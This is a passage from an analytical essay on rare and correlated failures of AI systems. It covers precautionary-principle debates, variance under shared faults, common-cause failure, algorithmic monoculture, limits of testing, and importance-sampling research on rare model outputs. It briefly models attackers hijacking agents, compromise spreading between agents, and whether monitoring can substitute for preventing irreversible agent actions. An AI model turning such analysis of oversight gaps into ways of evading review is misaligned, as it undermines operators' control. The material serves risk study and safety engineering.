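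Taleb and colleagues answer a version of this objection, that a principle of caution would stop people from crossing the road. They reply that pedestrians look before they cross, and that the risk isn't systemic because one person's death doesn't cause everyone else to die. They also argue that the Earth's survival through trillions of small natural variations is good evidence that everyday actions have practically no chance of ending life on it.

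The reply works well for roads but less well for the vaccine case, where both choices carry a systemic risk. For such cases, Taleb and colleagues recommend removing the source of a threat instead of adding a new intervention, because interventions have unforeseen effects. That is a sensible presumption when the threat comes from something people can stop doing, but a natural pandemic does not, so someone still has to compare the two risks.

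### Where to draw the line

If some risks are small enough to ignore, the precautionary principle must include a rule for identifying them. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) proves that two natural rules lead to problems if a large enough ordinary benefit can sometimes justify a small increase in the risk of catastrophe.

A rule that ignores small differences in risk can produce circular preferences. Suppose each policy in a series is slightly riskier and more beneficial than the one before. A planner following this rule could prefer each policy to its predecessor because the extra risk is negligible, yet prefer the first policy to the final one because the total increase in risk is large enough to matter.

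The other rule ignores any risk below a threshold. A regulator following it could approve a hundred chemicals one at a time, even if their combined risk is far above the threshold. Stefánsson argues that to avoid this, the regulator would have to evaluate every present and future decision together, which is impossible.

Per-request failures are an extreme case of the threshold problem. The service described earlier handles a billion requests a day, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of failure. A rule that ignored risks below one in a billion would permit every request, even though the service has a 31% chance of failing within a year. An operator can largely solve this by applying the threshold to a whole year's expected traffic. But if a thousand operators each stay just under their own yearly limit, society still faces a combined risk well above that limit.

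A third option is to minimise the probability of catastrophe first and consider ordinary benefits only to break ties. Bartha, DesRoches and Steel defend this approach, known as the lexical utility model, which can be used to compare two risks of ruin without treating either as infinite. But it requires giving up any ordinary benefit, however large, to reduce the probability of catastrophe even by one in a trillion.

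Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, argues that the model needs a precise point at which harm becomes catastrophic. Suppose a government defines catastrophe as a certain number of patients in intensive care, and is about to reject a lockdown because every expert's forecast falls at least one patient short of that number. If one unreliable expert then raises their forecast to that number, no economic benefit can justify staying open. A vague threshold avoids this jump, but it can produce circular choices or leave no option permissible. Stefánsson grants that the lexical model may still be useful in practice, and that some outcomes, such as human extinction, may differ in kind from a near miss.

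Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends the earlier impossibility proofs to cases where people know very little about the probabilities or can't put lives and money on one scale. Defenders of precaution sometimes argue that the proofs don't apply in such cases. The proofs make it hard to defend a precautionary rule that also allows trade-offs, but they don't show that caution is a mistake.

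### Whose ruin?

The same failure can ruin a user, a firm or a society, and the case for precaution differs for each. If a million people use the service in the first example, each with a 7% chance of irreversible harm over ten years, about 70,000 will be harmed. If the failures are independent, that total is predictable to within about 1%. A government can therefore weigh the harm against the benefits, as governments do with road deaths, even though each case is disastrous for the person harmed.

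Taleb and colleagues treat the risks people take with their own lives as mostly a matter of personal preference. That seems reasonable when a person knows and accepts the risk, but it is less convincing for a patient whose clinic uses an AI model without telling her.

An uninsured firm can't pay more for a failure than it has. At α = 1.1, the average failure costs $11,000, but a firm with only $100,000 would pay about $4,700 of that on average, and its creditors and victims would bear the rest. A firm that compared its own costs and benefits correctly could therefore still take risks that are bad for everyone else.

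One firm's bankruptcy rarely ruins an industry, since competitors can take over its customers. Eubanks models a similar kind of survival through numbers, in which each copy of some data has a 50% chance of failing every year. If the owner replaces failed copies and adds one more each year, the data have about a 29% chance of surviving forever. This result requires the copies to fail independently. If an event that destroys every copy at once has any constant yearly chance of happening, the chance of surviving forever is zero. Firms that all depend on one AI model are exposed to this kind of shared failure.

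## How correlation changes the distribution of failures

Requests to one model share its training, standing instructions and latest update, so a fault in any of these can make many of them fail on the same day. The expected number of failures is still Np, but correlation changes how they are spread over time, the chance of having none, and how many occur on the worst day.

### A failure rate that varies from day to day

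A simple way to model correlation is to let the failure rate be random. The rate on a given day is P, and its average over all days is p. P might be close to zero on most days and much higher on a day with a faulty update. For a given P, the day's N requests fail independently, so the number of failures X has mean NP and variance NP(1 − P).

The overall variance of X is the average variance within a day plus the variance of the daily mean:

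Var(X) = E[NP(1 − P)] + Var(NP).

Since the average of P² is p² + Var(P), the first term equals Np(1 − p) − N Var(P). The second equals N² Var(P). Together they come to

Var(X) = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)Var(P).

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the outcomes of two requests on the same day are. Both fail with probability p² + Var(P), which is Var(P) more than if they were independent. Dividing this excess by p(1 − p), the variance of a single outcome, gives ρ = Var(P)/[p(1 − p)]. The variance is therefore

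Var(X) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

If one request has failed, the chance that another request from the same day also fails is p + ρ(1 − p). When failures are rare enough that p is much smaller than ρ, this chance is close to ρ.

Because ρ is multiplied by N − 1, even a tiny correlation matters at high volume. At a billion requests a day, a correlation of one in a billion doubles the variance. The table gives the standard deviation of daily failures as a percentage of the mean, for an average failure rate of one in a million.

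| Correlation ρ | 1 billion requests a day | 10 billion requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 1% |
| 10^−9 | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| 10^−6 | 100% | 100% |
| 10^−3 | 3,160% | 3,160% |

If failures are independent, ten times the traffic cuts the standard deviation of the daily failure rate to about a third, because chance variation across requests averages out. A shared fault doesn't average out, because it gives every request that day the same failure probability, P. More requests only bring the observed rate closer to P, which may be far from the long-run average, p. As N grows, the standard deviation levels off at about √(ρ/p) times the mean.

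### A thousand failures every day or a million on one

Consider two services that each handle a billion requests a day and fail on one request in a million on average. At the first, failures are independent, so about 1,000 occur every day. At the second, failures occur only on one day in a thousand, when a fault makes one request in a thousand fail, causing about a million failures that day. The correlation ρ at the second service is about 0.001, as in the bottom row of the previous table.

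| | Independent failures | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures on a typical day | about 1,000 | 0 |
| Chance of any failure on a given day | near certain | 0.1% |
| Average over the worst 1% of days | about 1,080 | 100,000 |
| Chance of any failure in 1,000 days | near certain | 63% |
| Chance of a day with over 10,000 failures in 1,000 days | practically zero | 63% |

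The 63% is 1 − 0.999^1,000. Over 1,000 days, the expected total is a million failures for each service. The first service's total will almost certainly be within 0.3% of that number. The second has a 37% chance of no failures, a 37% chance of about a million and a 26% chance of two million or more.

The usual measures of risk give opposite rankings of the two services. The 99% value at risk is about 1,070 failures a day at the first service and zero at the second, because the second has no failures on 99.9% of days. But the 99% expected shortfall is about 90 times as high at the second.

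The second service also has a 69% chance of running for a whole year, or 365 billion requests, without a failure, so its operator could easily conclude that the model never fails. The effective sample size of one day's traffic is N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ], or about 1,000, so the day's billion requests are only as informative about p as 1,000 independent ones.

To predict how often bad days will come, an operator needs to know what kinds of shared fault are possible, as well as p and ρ. Suppose the daily failure rate had the same p and ρ as the second service but followed a gamma distribution, which allows for faults of every size. About one day in 73 would then have at least one failure, and about one in 4,600 would have more than a million.

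### When correlation helps and when it hurts

Correlation helps if any single failure is disastrous. For example, suppose each failure gives somebody working instructions for a biological weapon. On average, the first service would do this within a couple of minutes of opening, while the second has a 37% chance of never doing it in 1,000 days.

Correlation makes failures more harmful when the danger comes from many happening at once. A support team that can handle 1,100 cases a day would keep up at the first service. At the second, it would sit idle for years and then receive about 900 days of work in one day. If each failure costs the operator $100, the operator of the first service pays about $100,000 a day and can budget for it, while the operator of the second pays nothing until it suddenly owes $100 million. A firm with $10 million in reserve would survive the first pattern but not the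 second.

Correlation does not change the average cost when harms add up, as with small refunds that the operator can afford. It also does not change a user's chance of harm on any one request, which is one in a million at both services.

Another advantage of clustered faults is that they are much easier to notice than a steady 1,000 failures in a billion requests. If the operator of the second service found the fault and withdrew the update after an hour, about 42,000 requests would fail instead of a million, and the long-run failure rate would fall by 96%. Early detection helps less when the harm is irreversible.

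### Steps that share a session

A fault may affect only people who write in one language, or only one session. If traffic divides into independent clusters of n requests each, the variance becomes Np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where ρ now measures the correlation within a cluster. Faults confined to small clusters therefore affect the service as a whole much less than a fault in the model that all the clusters use.

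For example, an agent might misread its instructions at the start of a session and then get many later steps wrong. Suppose this happens in one session in 1,000, and 10% of the steps in such a session fail. Steps in other sessions never fail, so the overall failure rate is one in 10,000 steps. At that rate, independent failures would affect about 2% of 200-step sessions. With these correlated failures, only about 0.1% of sessions are affected, but each has about 20 failures.

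A provider that runs five million such sessions a day would expect 100,000 failed steps, with a standard deviation of about 1,450, compared with 316 if all steps were independent. The provider would hardly notice the difference, since the misreadings happen in thousands of unrelated sessions. Correlation matters much more to a customer who runs one important session a year, because it makes her much less likely to have a problem but much more likely to have a serious one.

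Correlation within a session also makes retries less useful. If failures were independent, a step and its retry would both fail once in 100 million attempts, but in this example they both fail once in 100,000. Restarting the task in a new session should work better if the agent misread the instructions by chance and not because they were ambiguous.

### Versions that inherit faults

Suppose a developer replaces its model every few months, and each of ten releases has a 1% chance of a severe fault. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one release has a fault is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. If each release instead inherits its predecessor's faults and adds none, the probability is 1%, but the fault then lasts through all ten releases.

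The expected number of faulty releases is 0.1 in both cases. Whether inheritance is better depends on how the harm grows with the number of faulty releases. A fault that leaks a secret on its first day does most of its harm in one release, so inheritance is better. If a fault causes slightly wrong medical advice, ten faulty releases are roughly ten times as bad as one, so the expected harm is about the same in both cases.

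Real releases probably fall somewhere between these extremes, since developers reuse some data and methods and change others. Suppose each release has a 90% chance of keeping its predecessor's condition, faulty or sound, and otherwise has a new 1% chance of a fault. The chance of at least one faulty release in ten is 1.9%. When at least one is faulty, about five of the ten are faulty on average.

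Inheritance also makes an old safety record informative about a new release. Suppose that when a release has a severe fault, users have a 50% chance of exposing it while that release is in service. If releases are independent, nine clean releases are no evidence about the tenth, which still has a 1% chance of a fault. If releases inherit everything, the chance for the tenth falls to about one in 50,000. With 90% inheritance, it falls to about 0.18%, and no safety record, however long, could bring it below 0.1%, the chance of a new fault in the latest release. A clean record is also weaker evidence if users start making new kinds of requests, because earlier releases never faced them.

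Retraining a model doesn't necessarily remove a fault. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish errors caused by the training data from errors caused by random choices during training. Retraining on the same data with new random choices can fix only the second kind. If one training run gets a particular case wrong with probability q, t models trained on independent datasets all get it wrong with probability q^t. Models that share a dataset can all get it wrong much more often.

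Cohen and colleagues give the example of a small group of qualified people who happen to be missing from the training data. Models trained on that data have no evidence that would distinguish this group, so they may all reject its members, even if the models are very accurate overall. If the group makes up one person in 10,000, a random dataset of 10,000 people has a 37% chance of missing it entirely. With 50,000 people, the chance falls to 0.7%. They prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data needed must grow in proportion to the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the acceptable chance that every model fails on the case.

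Researchers have found that repeated training on one dataset helps if the training method is replicable. A replicable method will very probably produce the same model from a different sample of data if its random choices stay the same. Its errors depend mostly on those choices, so retraining with different random choices can remove the errors.

Cohen and colleagues analyse classifiers that several firms use at the same time. Their distinction probably also applies to successive releases of a language model, since a developer that trains each release on largely the same data could carry a gap in those data into many releases.

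### Common-cause failure and backup systems

Reliability engineers call several failures with one shared cause a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that these failures matter because they can defeat redundancy, the use of backups in case a component fails. The nuclear industry led the work on them, starting with a 1975 American study of reactor safety.

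The simplest method is the beta-factor model. It attributes a share β of each component's failures to a common cause that disables the whole group, and treats the rest as independent. If each of two backup pumps fails when needed with probability q, the chance that both fail is about

βq + [(1 − β)q]².

Suppose q is one in 1,000. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in a million. If β is 10%, both fail about one time in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. A third pump would lower the risk of all the pumps failing to one in a billion if failures were independent, but with a common cause the risk would still be about one in 10,000. The risk never falls below βq, however many pumps the plant adds.

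The same limit applies when a developer uses one AI model to check another's answers. If both come from the same base model and share 10% of each model's mistakes, extra checkers from that base model soon stop helping. A different kind of check, such as a fixed spending limit, might help much more.

PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, calls this model the most basic of its kind because it assumes that a common cause always disables every component in the group. That assumption is too extreme for most faults in AI models. The fault in the central example, which affects one request in 1,000, is closer to another standard method, the binomial failure rate model, in which a shared shock gives each component a fixed chance of failing.

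O'Connor and Mosleh's *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment* describes the alpha-factor model as one of the most widely adopted alternatives. The model uses past failures to estimate how often one, two, three or more components fail together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission maintains a database and software for this purpose. AI developers could use the same method to count how many products each fault affects, if they recorded faults consistently.

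Engineers must also decide which components belong in the same group. In a report, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the components in such a group as usually similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, and warns that uncertain modelling can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure. Similarly, two products that use the same AI model with different instructions and permissions may share fewer faults than engineers would expect from the common model.

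When inspectors find a deficiency that could have affected every backup in a system, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission raises its estimate of the chance that all the backups fail together. That increase often accounts for much of the finding's importance. By the same reasoning, a company that finds a fault in one AI product should worry more about every product that might share it, even those with clean records.

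### Competing firms that use the same algorithm

Someone who is wrongly refused a loan can usually apply to another bank. If five banks each wrongly reject her with probability 10%, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject her is one in 100,000. If the banks use the same model, that chance could be 10%. This use of the same algorithm by many decision-makers is called algorithmic monoculture. The shared algorithm's errors may fall on the same people, or an unexpected change in conditions may make it fail everywhere at once.

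In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that it can be harmful even without such a change. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each taking its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

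For example, suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and only one candidate is good. A human evaluator ranks her first 50% of the time and otherwise ranks the three at random. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time and otherwise ranks them at random. The firm that chooses first hires her 80% of the time with the algorithm and 67% of the time with its own evaluator. But if both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires her only 90% of the time, compared with about 92% if both use their own evaluators.

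The difference arises at the second firm. If the first firm misses the good candidate because of a bad ranking, a second firm using the same ranking may well miss her too, while an independent evaluator gives her another chance. Each firm still does better with the algorithm, whatever its competitor chooses, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than if neither had. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow everyone's journey.

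The effect depends on how much more accurate the algorithm is. In this example, a shared algorithm is the better choice for both firms if it identifies the good candidate more than 75% of the time, not counting lucky guesses. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove only that some algorithm that is more accurate can make things worse under their conditions, not that most such algorithms do.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on how much total welfare can be lost in a related hiring market, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk. It leaves open how large the loss is in several other models. Both results could be right, since a loss can be real but small, as in the example. The case for independent models is also weaker when users don't compete, because two people can get the same correct answer from a chatbot without either losing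 out.

### A shared risk that a larger fleet cannot remove

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) use ideas from bank regulation to analyse large numbers of agents that share a model. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

Nagaraj and Lee begin with a single agent. They define its expected harm as the probability of a harmful action, times the action's severity, times its reach. Severity accounts for the chance that somebody detects and repairs the damage. Reach is the number of accounts, records or dollars the action can affect. A bank similarly estimates its expected loss on a loan as the probability of default, times the share of the debt it would lose, times the amount outstanding.

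Multiplying the averages of these three factors can underestimate the average loss, because the factors can rise together. An attacker who takes control of an agent might make harmful actions more likely, hide the evidence and gain access to more accounts. In a simulated customer-service deployment, Nagaraj and Lee found an average loss of $1,775 per session, about twice the $838 they got by multiplying the averages. Attacks were present in 3% of all sessions but in 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

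They then consider many agents at once. Each agent's loss is the sum of an independent part, which averages μ, and a shared shock, such as a bad model update. The shock costs each agent M and happens with probability s. As the number of agents grows, the independent parts average out, but the shock does not. For a shock rarer than 1 − τ, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

Ms/(1 − τ) + μ,

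where τ is 0.95 for the worst 5% of cases and 0.99 for the worst 1%. This is a floor that no increase in the number of agents can lower. With M = 1, s = 3%, μ = 0.15 and τ = 0.95, it is 0.75, while the expected loss is only 0.18. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. For the shared-fault service, M is a million failures, s is 0.1%, μ is zero and τ is 0.99, which gives the 100,000 failures in the earlier table.

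In another simulation, one agent needed $2,245 of cover against unusually large recoverable losses. The requirement fell to $153 per agent with 256 independent agents, but only to $782 per agent when the 256 agents shared a base model.

Using different models would remove this source of correlation, but Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents can also create shared risk by copying each other. In one example, the agents share no model, but each agent's harm rises with the average harm of the others, and this influence is stronger in a crisis. Expected shortfall is about 0.29, compared with an average loss of 0.17. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that no experiment has yet tested their conjecture that the influence is stronger in a crisis.

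A fault can also spread from agent to agent through shared passwords or tools. In one model, the fault dies out if each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average. If the average is two, a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the agents. Dividing the agents into four isolated groups would limit an outbreak that starts in one group to about 20% of all agents, but an attacker who started an outbreak in every group could still reach 80%. Isolation also has to cover ordinary messages, since a compromised agent might persuade another to take a harmful action.

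### Whether monitoring can replace prevention

Nagaraj and Lee's strongest claim is that monitoring cannot replace prevention when harm is irreversible. Prevention means making an action impossible for the agent, for example by withholding permission to send large payments. In their model, the avoidable part of the floor is proportional to the product of two shares: the share of agents exposed to the shared shock and the share of irreversible actions that remain possible. Halving either share halves the avoidable part, but more monitoring has no effect on it.

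The claim depends on the assumption that review cannot stop the irreversible act. That is reasonable for a payment that goes through immediately, because a reviewer who reads the log afterwards is too late, but less reasonable for one that waits in a queue where a reviewer can cancel it. Nagaraj and Lee accept that review can partly replace prevention if it can sometimes block the action.

The less loss the firm can accept, the better the review would have to be. In the example, the firm tolerates an expected shortfall of $2,500 in the worst 1% of sessions, but irreversible losses alone bring it to about $148,000. To meet the limit, review would have to stop at least 98% of irreversible actions, whatever their size. That might be possible for a few large payments a day, but it would be much harder for millions of small actions.

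An earlier simulation in the same paper does let reviewers stop irreversible actions. Review alone reduced the chance of a catastrophic action to about 0.066% per session, below the chosen limit of 0.1%. But at a million sessions a year, that would still mean about 660 catastrophes. This argument for prevention is more convincing than the formal proof because it doesn't assume that review is useless. It depends on the volume of sessions and how often reviewers make mistakes.

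Part of the disagreement is also over what counts as prevention. In a medical example, Nagaraj and Lee count mandatory human approval as prevention because the agent cannot complete the action on its own. Many people would call that review. Under their definition, the claim is mainly that someone or something has to stop an irreversible action before it happens, which is hard to dispute. But human approvers can make mistakes, so requiring approval is weaker prevention than removing the agent's permission.

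Nagaraj and Lee chose all the parameters in these examples to show how the model behaves and did not estimate them from real deployments, so the $782 and the 660 catastrophes are not forecasts. The probability of a shared shock is especially hard to estimate because an operator may have seen only one such event, or none.

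## What tests can establish about very small failure rates

An operator who has tested a model many times without a failure can put an upper limit on its failure rate. If the model fails with probability p on each of n independent tests, it passes them all with probability (1 − p)^n. That probability is 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

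An upper bound of one in 1,000 on the failure rate takes 3,000 tests with no failures, and a bound of one in a billion takes three billion. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of tests, so the tester would need about 4.7 billion tests to support the one-in-a-billion bound.

If the true failure rate were above the bound, the n tests would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The probability that the true rate is below the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the tester believed beforehand. A tester who had thought every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely would arrive at almost the same bound, but she should also give only about even odds that the next n requests will all succeed. After three billion tests without a failure, she should give a service that handles a billion requests a day less than a 1% chance of a year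 without failures.

### The limit in aircraft software

Aircraft software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. Civil airliners must have fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement isn't excessive, because even a system that just meets it has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

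In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test life-critical software with a very low failure rate. If the probability of failure is 10^−9 per ten-hour flight, the mean time to failure is ten billion hours. One computer would have to run for over a million years before its testers could expect a failure, and 10,000 copies would have to run for 114 years.

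Reliability growth models might shorten testing by extrapolating from the improvement seen as each bug is fixed. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from six programs. For one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

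Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing has diminishing returns because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

AI developers have the advantage of being able to test quickly. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but run quickly in tests. A chat service receives inputs too fast to fit that exception, but its developer can run thousands of separate conversations at once. ChatGPT already handles three billion messages in about a day. At a tenth of a cent per test, three billion tests would cost $3 million. The developer would have to pay again for every update, unless it had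 good reason to think the update had introduced no new faults.

Testing also requires judging three billion answers. A later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), points out that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment then matter more. One such doubt is about the oracle, the procedure that decides whether an answer is correct. If an automatic grader misses half of all failures at random, the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no detected failures doubles. If it misses one kind of failure completely, no number of tests can bound the rate of that kind. A grader that wrongly flags one good answer in a million would also produce 3,000 false alarms for people to check.

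### What prior evidence can add

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how its developers built it. Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that combining this evidence with test results supports stronger claims but still doesn't establish very small failure rates. They still thought so in 2011, when they wrote that the shortfall was often several orders of magnitude. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing is feasible.

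A 2011 article argues that good engineering practice is mainly evidence that a system is perfect, meaning that it has no fault of the relevant kind. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a fault is absent, and thinks it would cause one failure in a million requests if present. After three million tests without a failure, the probability that the fault is present falls from 10% to about 0.6%. But if the fault would cause only one failure in a billion requests, the same tests lower the probability only to 9.97%. For very rare failures, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the engineer's initial judgement.

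A simple program, such as one that blocks payments above $1,000, could plausibly never fail. This is less plausible for a language model, which chooses its words partly at random and usually gives even very bad replies some small probability. Prior evidence may therefore justify more confidence in the limits around a model than in the model itself.

Some safety engineers reject all numerical claims about design faults because they think demanding impossible proofs wastes effort and encourages self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that anyone who recommends one set of practices over another is already claiming that the first leads to fewer accidents. They also argue that a calculation showing little ground for confidence is useful because the public can learn from it what nobody has demonstrated.

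### Repeated samples of the same prompt

The rule of three assumes independent tests, but AI developers often sample many replies to the same prompt. A prompt's elicitation probability is the probability that it produces a given behaviour. If this is high for a few prompts and near zero for the rest, sampling one prompt repeatedly reveals little about the others.

For example, suppose a developer samples 1,000 prompts 100 times each and sees no failures. If the tests were independent, the 95% bound would be 3/100,000, or 0.003%. But if the correlation ρ between replies to the same prompt is 0.5, the effective sample size is

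100,000/(1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 1,980,

and the bound is about 0.15%, which is 50 times as high.

This bound is easiest to understand if each bad prompt fails half the time. A hundred samples will almost certainly expose any bad prompt in the test, so a clean result means there were almost certainly none among the 1,000. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of all prompts could still be bad, so the overall failure rate could be up to 0.15%. Other patterns with the same correlation give different bounds. If elicitation probabilities follow a beta distribution, a common model for varying probabilities, the bound is about 0.06%.

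Sampling each prompt only once would have given a bound of 0.3%, so taking 100 times as many samples only halves the bound. Even with unlimited samples, 1,000 prompts would be worth at most 2,000 independent tests. The developer would do better to use 100,000 different prompts once each. A bound of one in a billion at this correlation would require at least 1.5 billion different prompts.

A developer can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because every result is the same. They have to estimate it from more common failures instead and hope that rare ones behave similarly.

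### Importance sampling

If failures are concentrated on certain inputs, a tester can save effort by testing those inputs more often and then correcting the estimated failure rate for the oversampling. This method is called importance sampling.

Suppose all failures come from 0.1% of inputs, and these inputs fail 1% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. With direct sampling, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np), where n is the number of tests and p is the failure rate. Reducing that error to 10% takes about ten million tests, which would produce about 100 failures.

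The tester could instead proceed as follows:

1. Choose a new distribution of inputs, called the proposal distribution. Here it takes half of the tests from the risky 0.1% and half from everything else.
2. Draw 20,000 tests from it. About 10,000 will come from the risky inputs, and about 100 of those will fail.
3. Give each failure a weight equal to its input's probability in the original distribution divided by its probability in the proposal. The risky inputs are 500 times as common in the test as in the original distribution, so each failure among them has a weight of 1/500.
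4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of tests. The result is 100 × (1/500)/20,000, or one in 100,000.

The error is again about 10%, because the estimate still depends on about 100 failures. The tester needed only one five-hundredth as many tests to get it.

An importance-sampling estimate of the failure rate is correct on average as long as the proposal distribution can produce every input that might fail. How much the method reduces the number of tests depends on knowing which inputs are likely to fail, and a tester who doesn't know must first find out.

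### Searching for failures in maths problems

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, automated this search. They took nine questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions that strong models answer almost perfectly, and turned them into templates whose names and numbers could be changed. They generated about 100,000 versions of each question, then tested three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

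A problem counted as a failure when the majority answer from several attempts, up to 24, was wrong or the vote was tied. Voting removes most occasional errors and leaves the problems that a model gets wrong repeatedly.

These failures were often highly concentrated on particular numbers. In one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Asked for 2/7 of 84 balls, it answered 12 instead of 24. In another, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when a recipe's ratio of sugar to water ended in 1, which led the model to needlessly convert cups into teaspoons. In a third, 81% of Gemini's failures involved an area of 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

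Kim and colleagues found such values with the cross-entropy method, which learns a proposal distribution from the failures it encounters. At first, every value in a template is equally likely. After each batch of problems, the method calculates how often each value appears among the failures, using weights to correct for values it has already made more common. It then moves the proposal a tenth of the way towards those frequencies and repeats the process, for ten rounds in total.

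Suppose 2/7 is one of 20 possible fractions but appears in 82% of failures. Its probability in the proposal would rise from 5% to about 13% after one round and 55% after ten. Kim and colleagues then mixed the learned distribution with the original one, so that every problem could still appear. If the original makes up 10% of the mixture, every problem remains at least a tenth as likely as before, so no failure can have a weight above 10.

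The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini on the template with the area of 35. At that rate, the method would need about 6,400 problems where a direct test needed a million. But with the largest votes and a 10% mixture, the median saving across 17 combinations of model and template was a factor of about 4.6, and only five combinations exceeded ten. There was no saving for Gemini on one template, where the model failed on 2.6% of the problems and its failures were spread much more evenly.

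The method could still distinguish models that ordinary benchmarks would rank as equal. On one template, all three models answered more than 99.9% of problems correctly, but gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254%, Gemini on 0.0328% and Qwen on 0.0614%. Over a million such problems, Qwen would make about 614 mistakes and gpt-oss-20b about 254, a 2.4-fold difference.

A new user would probably save somewhat less than Kim and colleagues reported. They compared many test sizes, kept those whose 99% confidence intervals contained the true rate 98% to 100% of the time, and reported the most efficient of these. They could check this because they had stored many answers to every problem, which a developer facing a new task would not have. They also counted one inference per problem, however many attempts the vote used.

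Majority votes also differ from ordinary use, where a person usually sees one answer. Kim and colleagues expect the method to work less well on single answers, whose errors are less consistent. The results therefore show that repeatable failures can be highly concentrated, but not how concentrated all failures are.

### Varying the prompt or the reply

A request can fail because the prompt is unusual or because the model happens to produce a bad reply by chance. Most research on estimating rare failures varies either the prompt or the reply and holds the other fixed. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) did much to define the problem, with methods that vary the prompt. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) introduced RareTrap, which also varies the prompt but needs no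 access to the model's internals. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) presented a method that fixes the prompt and varies the reply.

| Work | What varies | Access needed | Rarest failures in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Random strings of tokens | Model internals | About 1 in a billion |
| Kim and colleagues | Names and numbers in a maths question | Prompts and replies | About 1 in 10,000 |
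| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts built with a second model | Prompts and replies | About 1 in 4,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | The reply to one prompt | Control over generation; internals for the best version | About 1 in 80,000 |

A service's failure rate depends on how often users send each prompt and how often the model fails when given it. If one request in a million contains a certain prompt, and the model gives a dangerous reply to that prompt one time in 1,000, the prompt adds one in a billion to the overall rate. Liu and colleagues' method could estimate the one-in-1,000 rate, but somebody would still need to find the prompt and estimate how often people use it.

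#### Starting with tiny models

Wu and Hilton studied models with one, two or four layers, tiny by current standards. They fed the models random strings, such as hexadecimal characters or fragments of Python code, and estimated the probability that a particular token would come next. The models always chose their most likely token, so all the randomness came from the input. Wu and Hilton used about 4.3 billion samples per model and type of input to establish the true probabilities, which were between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model.

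Researchers have compared two ways to estimate how often a language model produces a rare output, in this case a particular target token. The importance sampling methods searched for inputs likely to produce that token, using gradients to measure how much each input token raised its score. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal activity or output scores on ordinary inputs and uses it to estimate how often the model would produce the token. One version splits the internal activity for each input into two parts and treats the parts as independent. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

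Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates overall. That version of extrapolation came next and also beat direct sampling, which almost never turns up the target token at these probabilities. Wu and Hilton still favour more work on extrapolation, because it doesn't need to find an input that fails. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces one particular code is practically impossible, but estimating that code's probability is easy, because the codes behave like random numbers.

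#### RareTrap and subset simulation

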